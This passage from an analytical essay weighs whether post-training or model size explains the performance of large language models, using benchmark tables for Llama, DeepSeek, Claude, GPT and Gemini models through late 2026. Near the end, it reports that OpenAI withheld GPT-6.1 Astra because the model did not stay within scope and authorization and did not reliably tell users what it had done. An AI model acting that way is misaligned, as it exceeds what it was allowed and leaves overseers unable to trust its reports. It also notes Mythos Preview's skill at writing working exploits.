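| DeepSeek-V3-Base to R1-Zero | 15.6 → 77.9 | – → 75.8 | 100,000 H800 hours | Nothing |
| DeepSeek-V3 to R1 | 39.2 → 79.8 | – → 71.5 | 147,000 H800 hours, including R1-Zero | New post-training from the base, with about 800,000 SFT examples |
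| Llama 3.1 405B to Ultra (253 billion) | 20.0 → 80.8 | 43.4 → 76.0 | 140,000 H100 hours for reasoning | Smaller architecture, 153 billion more tokens, SFT on R1's answers |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Super (49 billion) | 25.8 → 67.5 | 50.5 → 66.7 | Not given; no reasoning stage | Smaller architecture, 40 billion more tokens, SFT on R1's answers |
| Llama 3.1 8B to Nano (8 billion) | 10.0 → 61.3 | 25.3 → 54.1 | Not given; no reasoning stage | SFT on R1's answers |

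The large base models were clearly capable of more than their first chat versions could do. But the 8-billion-parameter model also gained 51 points on AIME, compared with 61 for the model that began with 405 billion parameters. A 50-point AIME gain from retraining GPT-4.5 would therefore not have shown, by itself, that the model's size was useful.

### Can small models catch up?

Small models can gain a lot from distillation, or learning from a larger model. NVIDIA used reinforcement learning for reasoning only on Ultra, partly to save resources and partly because preliminary experiments suggested that distillation worked better for smaller models. DeepSeek had reached the same conclusion. This is indirect evidence that small base models have less to gain from reinforcement learning, but NVIDIA did not publish those experiments' results.

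After SFT alone, the 49-billion-parameter Super scored 63.8% on GPQA, less than three points behind Ultra. On AIME 2024, it was 11 points behind Ultra and only one point ahead of the 8-billion-parameter Nano.

Uneven training may explain why Super was so close to Nano. NVIDIA made four passes over Nano's reasoning examples but only one over Super's. Smaller trials had suggested that Super would keep improving for three or four passes with a higher learning rate, but NVIDIA wrote that limited compute and time prevented it from training Super this way. NVIDIA therefore gave the larger model less post-training than it wanted to, for the reasons that the post-training explanation proposes.

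Alibaba's QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, nearly matched DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2024, scoring 79.5% against 79.8%. It was further behind on AIME 2025, with 65.8% against 70.0%, and much further behind on GPQA, with 58.8% against 71.5%. R1 has far more total parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, not many more than QwQ-32B uses. The gap may be wider on GPQA because competition mathematics depends mainly on computation per token, while science questions also depend on how much knowledge the model can store. GPT-4.5 likewise gained more from its size on GPQA than on AIME.

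On a narrow task, training for that task can matter far more than model size. Wu and colleagues' smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, completed 34.9% of the travel plans after training. They report a success rate below 15% for Kimi K2.5, which belongs to the same family as the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. A developer whose customers need only one such task would have little reason to pay for a very large model.

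Better post-training can also put a smaller general-purpose model ahead of a larger one. Llama 3.3 70B came out several months after Llama 3.1 405B, and its post-training was probably better. Bercovich and colleagues give these scores for the two models:

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 81.4 | 88.6 |
| RULER (texts of 128,000 tokens) | 52.2 | 73.7 |
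| HumanEval (short programs) | 84.1 | 86.0 |
| MATH-500 | 73.6 | 69.6 |
| GPQA | 50.5 | 43.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 25.8 | 20.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 92.1 | 89.2 |
| Arena Hard (preferences of a judge model) | 72.9 | 66.2 |

The larger model was still ahead in academic knowledge and in handling long texts, but it had fallen behind in mathematics, difficult science questions and following instructions. Someone comparing the two products might have concluded that the extra 335 billion parameters were mostly wasted.

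The 405-billion-parameter model looked worse than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B until NVIDIA retrained both. After retraining, Ultra, which began as the 405-billion-parameter model, beat Super, which began as Llama 3.3 70B, by 13 points on AIME 2024 and nine on GPQA. This reversal is the closest public parallel to what the post-training explanation claims about GPT-4.5.

This comparison is not a fair test of size, though. Ultra got more additional pretraining than Super, as well as the reasoning stage that Super lacked. Before that stage, Ultra was already 11 points ahead on AIME and three ahead on GPQA, so reinforcement learning can't account for its whole lead. Ultra also costs much more to run, because it needs eight H100 chips, while NVIDIA designed Super to fit on one.

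## Do the large models released since late 2025 bear the explanation out?

After NVIDIA retrained two Llama models, the one that began with 405 billion parameters overtook the one that began with 70 billion. If the post-training explanation is right, new very large models across the industry should likewise have beaten smaller ones once reasoning training matured, and by enough that few people found them disappointing.

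Several of the strongest models released since late 2025 are probably very large, but their developers have not said how large. As of October 2026, no closed frontier model released that year had a reliable public estimate of its training compute. Prices, leaks and companies' rankings of their own products give some idea of size, although prices also depend on hardware and competition. Epoch AI forecast that OpenAI's next flagship would use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this yet.

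### What is known about Claude Mythos Preview

The main test case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic found the model so good at discovering and exploiting software flaws that it limited access to selected partners, who use the model to defend their systems.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the training of Mythos Preview only briefly. Anthropic pretrained the model on public web pages, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, then gave it "substantial post-training". Anthropic also analysed the model's extended thinking and its behaviour during reinforcement learning, so Mythos Preview evidently had the reasoning stage that GPT-4.5 lacked. The card doesn't give the model's parameter count, its training compute, or the division of that compute between pretraining and post-training.

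Everything else about the model's size comes from outsiders. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an independent analysis, cites a leak that described Mythos Preview as part of a new tier called Capybara, larger and more capable than Anthropic's Opus models. It also quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who speculated, based on Anthropic's total chip supply, that training took around 10²⁷ FLOP. That would be four times Chow's figure for GPT-4.5 and about 19 times the estimate for Behemoth.

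If Anthropic used the proportions that Nesov assumed for GPT-4.5, Greenblatt's figure implies about 1.2 trillion active parameters and 9 trillion in total, roughly the most that one GB200 rack can hold. This estimate combines two guesses, but it shows why a company might have waited for newer hardware before training and serving such a model.

### How large was the jump?

Anthropic measured the model's progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The method assumes that each model has an ability θ and that each benchmark has a difficulty b and a steepness a. In its usual form:

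expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Anthropic fits θ, a and b to all the known scores, which lets it compare models tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic used about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores don't match Epoch AI's public ones.

Anthropic then plotted the ability of its best models against time and fitted two straight lines that meet at a chosen model. If they meet at Claude Opus 4.5, the rate of progress rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If they meet at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of about 4.3.

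*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reads the scores off Anthropic's chart as about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the two models two months apart, but at the earlier rate the eight-point gain would have taken about six months. The "over eight months" in the title comes from multiplying two months by 4.28. The six- and eight-month figures differ because a rate of 67.4 points a year would add 11 points in two months rather than eight, so the scores read off the chart may be slightly wrong.

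The higher ratio is fragile because the steeper line depends on only two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and the time between them. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months later with the same score, the ratio would have been about 2.1. Anthropic's staff were also using an early version of Mythos Preview by 24 February, 19 days after the release of Opus 4.6. The company must have developed the two models partly in parallel, so the two months between announcements don't measure how long the improvement took.

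The score is also uncertain because few benchmarks are hard enough for the model. On a benchmark with a = 0.2, one extra percentage point implies about 0.2 points more ability near the middle of the scale, but 3.5 points more between 98% and 99%. Small measurement errors therefore matter much more for a model that scores near the top of most tests. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty. The company may also have worked hardest on the skills its internal benchmarks measure.

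The technology writer Ramez Naam tried to convert Anthropic's scores to the public scale and found a less impressive jump. He did the conversion with Claude's help, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that at least one of the converted scores doesn't match the public figure. When Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models from its data, the upward bend varied a lot in size but remained. Mythos Preview was therefore at least on trend and probably above it, as the fourth prediction requires.

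### Was it the base or the reinforcement learning?

Greenblatt expects larger or better pretraining to account for much of the improvement in both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's next model, then known as Spud. But *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that 10²⁷ FLOP is roughly what Epoch AI's long-run trend in training compute predicts. A normal increase in compute doesn't easily explain an unusual increase in ability, unless Anthropic's earlier models were below that trend.

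Anthropic credits the gains it could identify to human research. The people involved told Anthropic in interviews that they had made the advances without much help from AI. The company keeps the details secret and has not said publicly whether the research concerned pretraining or post-training.

Targeted reinforcement learning could also explain the jump, especially in cybersecurity. Cyberattacks suit RLVR very well because there is a vast amount of open-source software to practise on, and checking automatically whether an attack succeeded is far easier than devising one. Anthropic also already had isolated test environments for training models to write software. On this view, Mythos Preview's dramatic gains came from new training tasks, and its size added broad but modest ones. A smaller base model with the same training could then get close to Mythos Preview on those tasks. This explanation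 relies on a guess about what Anthropic trained the model to do.

The table shows some of Anthropic's results. In CyberGym, a model has to reproduce known flaws in real software from a short description. The other tests come from Anthropic's set of AI research tasks.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, flaws reproduced | 67% | 83% |
| Writing a compiler, complex tests passed | 65.8% | 77.2% |
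| Speeding up the training of a language model | 34 times | 52 times |
| Speeding up low-level code for a chip | 190 times (427 with experimental agent software) | 399 times |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot, score | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Forecasting a time series, error (lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 |

Mythos Preview failed about half as often as Opus 4.6 on CyberGym and a third less often on the compiler tests. The gap was much wider when Anthropic asked models to write working attacks on the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded reliably and could use four different flaws.

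The improvement extends well beyond cybersecurity, which is evidence for a better base model. But a program can check the result of every task in the table, so reinforcement learning on similar tasks could also have produced these gains. A single score can also mislead. On the chip-code task, Opus 4.6 did better than Mythos Preview when Opus had better software around it.

An outside group tested both models on an unpublished machine-learning problem, which Anthropic could not have used for training. Mythos Preview found four of the five key insights and Opus 4.6 found two. The group estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and test those four. It also warned that the task had a clear measure of success and quick feedback, so it may have been unusually easy to automate.

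Recall of obscure facts is a better test of the base model, because even heavy reasoning training did little to improve o3-mini's recall. Mythos Preview scores much higher than earlier Claude models on tests such as SimpleQA. This suggests a larger or better base model, but it doesn't show that the base model produced Mythos Preview's cybersecurity skills.

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.7 fell on the old trend line. If the secret advance had been a post-training method that worked on models of any size, Anthropic would have had reason to use it on Opus 4.7. That suggests the jump came from Mythos Preview's base model. However, Anthropic may have finished most of Opus 4.7's training before the method was ready, or left out the cybersecurity tasks because it planned to release the model widely.

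The decisive experiment would be to give an Opus-sized base model and the Mythos Preview base model the same reinforcement learning, then compare them on tasks both inside and outside that training. Only Anthropic could run this experiment, because no one else has both base models.

Both accounts are compatible with a large model that does well after mature post-training, but they differ on how good GPT-4.5 could have become. If Mythos Preview's performance comes mostly from reinforcement learning, a reasoning version of GPT-4.5 would probably have been much better than the released model but only slightly better than a smaller model with the same training.

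### How quickly can a developer post-train a new base?

OpenAI released Spud as GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* presents the release as the end of a long period in which OpenAI improved its models mainly through post-training. The "first" in the title may be wrong, because tests of the models' knowledge of past events suggest that GPT-5.2 already had a different base from GPT-5.1.

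The same kind of test suggests that GPT-5.5's pretraining text ran to the end of 2024, which is probably later than GPT-4.5's could have run. OpenAI therefore seems to have pretrained a new model instead of adding reasoning training to GPT-4.5's base, which would have been the most direct test of the post-training explanation.

GPT-5.5 may not be very large. It produces each token as quickly as GPT-5.4, and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it also needs fewer tokens, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). OpenAI charges $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for it, compared with $75 and $150 for GPT-4.5. It could be a larger model running on faster hardware, but it could equally be a better-trained base model of ordinary size, so its success is only weak evidence about very large models.

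GPT-5.5 is more useful as evidence about how quickly post-training can be done. Some press reports implied that OpenAI had finished pretraining Spud shortly before 24 March. If those reports were right, OpenAI completed the post-training and safety testing in about a month.

A month could be enough if OpenAI did not have to repeat all its earlier reinforcement learning. It might have used on-policy distillation from GPT-5.4, as DeepSeek did from its specialist models for DeepSeek-V4, though this could have passed on GPT-5.4's limitations. Kourabi and Patel write that developers also keep the logs of earlier training runs and feed them into later stages such as mid-training. A new base model can then learn from old rollouts before it generates its own.

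The press reports may also have been mistaken. OpenAI could have pretrained the model on older chips in 2025 and then experimented with reinforcement learning for six months or more. The final stage of that training always happens shortly before a release, so signs of late training don't show when the work began.

Mythos Preview leaves the same question open. It was already much more capable than Opus 4.6 in late February, which might mean that Anthropic now post-trains large models quickly. But Anthropic could have pretrained it at any time in 2025 and developed its reinforcement learning alongside that of Opus 4.5. The delay that discouraged OpenAI from training GPT-4.5 to reason has mostly disappeared if developers now need only weeks to post-train a large model. But if they still need half a year, the methods they use can be out of date by the time the model is released.

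OpenAI has published even less about GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI promoted it as "the world's best computer use model" and as the likely start of artificial general intelligence. Developers teach models to operate software largely through post-training, so the computer use claim is weak evidence about the base model. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed the model's size or training compute, or whether it shares a base with GPT-5.5.

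Judging by its prices, OpenAI appears to be selling a large model alongside a small one again. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists output prices per million tokens of $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $10 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra costs about a quarter as much as GPT-4.5 did, so price is a much smaller obstacle for large models than it was in early 2025.

### Did newer post-training put Gemini 3 Flash ahead of Gemini 3 Pro?

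Gemini 3 Pro is an unusually clear example of a large model with older post-training. Google released it on 18 November 2025 and the smaller, cheaper Gemini 3 Flash on 17 December. Google said in *Build with Gemini 3 Flash, frontier intelligence that scales with you* that Flash outperformed Pro at agentic coding, scoring 78% on SWE-bench Verified.

Google's Logan Kilpatrick attributed this to timing. According to TBPN Digest's *Google's Logan Kilpatrick on Gemini 3 Flash* (2025), the researchers gave Flash about a month's worth of post-training advances that were not ready when Pro shipped. The digest is a second-hand summary of his remarks, and Google has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of those advances.

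The delay is about what you would expect from the length of a large training run. In the earlier worked example, a run took nearly a month on the large model but only days on the small one. A team that fixes its recipe before the longer run will release a model with a recipe about a month old, while a team working on the small model can wait for the latest methods and still finish first.

Epoch AI tested both models independently. The table gives percentages, except for the Capabilities Index. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract visual puzzles.

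| Test | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 96 | 91 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 34 | 31 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75 | 73 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 89 | 93 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 152 | 153 |

Flash led in mathematics, puzzles and code, where reinforcement learning usually helps most. Pro led on difficult science questions, which depend more on knowledge, and was one point ahead overall. GPT-4.5 and o3-mini differed in the same way, but o3-mini led by about 50 points in mathematics.

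Chance could explain some of these differences, since SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks and a two-point gap is only about ten of them. Google may also have distilled Pro into Flash. Still, Kilpatrick's explanation fits the scores and doesn't assume any fault in Pro's base model.

A month's delay can't explain a failure as serious as Behemoth's. Gemini 3 Pro was one of the best models available when it came out, even though Kourabi and Patel believe Google still used little compute for post-training compared with its rivals. But customers who looked only at coding scores in late December would have seen little reason to pay for the larger model.

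### Claude Opus 5.5 against Claude Fable

Anthropic's models similarly changed places in 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, are one model with two levels of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). Anthropic released Opus 5.5 later that month and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* describes Opus as one of the smaller models that can consult Fable on hard problems.

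Google DeepMind published the figures in the table, except Anthropic's score for Fable 5.2, which TecAdmin reports. FrontierSWE 2 tests difficult software engineering, and the Artificial Analysis index combines nine benchmarks. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Model | Released in 2026 | FrontierSWE 2 (%) | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 56.3 | 49 |
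| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 62.3 | 58 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 69.9 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 65.5 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 55.0 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 61.2 | 59 |

Opus 5.5 beat the larger Fable 5.1 by six points on software engineering and nine on the general index. Someone comparing the two Claude models in October would have concluded that the larger one was a waste of money, as would someone comparing the two Llama models before NVIDIA retrained them. Within about seven weeks, a newer version of the large model, Fable 5.2, was nearly eight points ahead of Opus 5.5 on software engineering.

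Better post-training is a natural explanation for the reversal, but not the only one. TecAdmin gives June 2026 as the date of Fable 5.2's latest training data, so Anthropic may have changed its pretraining or mid-training too. The scores also come from the companies that sell the models, and each company chooses which benchmarks to publish and may run them differently.

Goel reports that Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most coding and office work, and moving to the larger Fable when a task is more complex. Cheaper models have also kept catching up with the previous generation of larger ones. Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) that the mid-sized Sonnet 5 performs close to Opus 4.8 at a lower price, and works with a degree of independence that had "required larger and more expensive models" a few months earlier.

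Size also seems to have brought only a modest advantage in cybersecurity. In an internal Anthropic test, Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, found 10.2% more software flaws than Opus 5.5. Targeted reinforcement learning on two sizes of model would produce roughly this gap. The result would also be consistent with Anthropic having trained Opus 5.5 on the larger model's successful attempts.

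Anthropic now sells the large model to the public, unlike in 2024. Output from Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million tokens, compared with $75 for Claude 3 Opus. Lower costs let a company keep a large model on sale for customers with difficult tasks, even when a smaller model is good enough for everyone else.

### Google's larger base models

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in July 2026 that the next generation would need "much larger base models" and that the company was training Gemini 4 (9to5Google, 2026). This is strong evidence that Google still expected a benefit from size after several years in which reasoning training drew most of the attention.

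The first version, Gemini 4 Argon, was a mixed success. It scored below Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on both measures in the table. Google announced a stronger version, Gemini 4 Carbon, two weeks after making Argon widely available. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, described Carbon as "building on Gemini 4 Argon", according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. Google gave both models the same introductory price.

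Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon on the Artificial Analysis index and six points higher on FrontierSWE 2. Two weeks is too short for a new large pretraining run, and the shared price suggests the models are similar in size. Carbon may therefore be the same base with more post-training, which would make it a good example of a large model that improves sharply without new pretraining. But Google could have pretrained Carbon earlier as a separate model, and it has not said whether it did.

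### Large models that arrived late or not at all

Released models give too favourable a picture, because companies can hold back the disappointing ones. The Decoder notes that Gemini 3.5 Pro had still not appeared when Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and Google then moved on to Gemini 4. Flash-Lite beat the larger Gemini 3 Flash by 54.2% to 49.6% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding test. Google was evidently improving its small models quickly while it struggled to deliver a large one. The difficulty with the large model could lie in pretraining, post-training or the cost of serving it.

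OpenAI has been more open about GPT-6.1 Astra, which it held back in September 2026. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. Developers shape such behaviour mainly in post-training, so this is a rare case in which a developer withheld one of its most capable models and named a problem that post-training should be able to fix.

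Nobody suggested that GPT-6.1 Astra reasoned badly, so its problem was different from GPT-4.5's. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later, on 17 November, after pausing the training of its most capable systems and resuming it without internet access. If the two versions share a base model, OpenAI needed only a few weeks of further post-training to turn a model it would not release into its new flagship.
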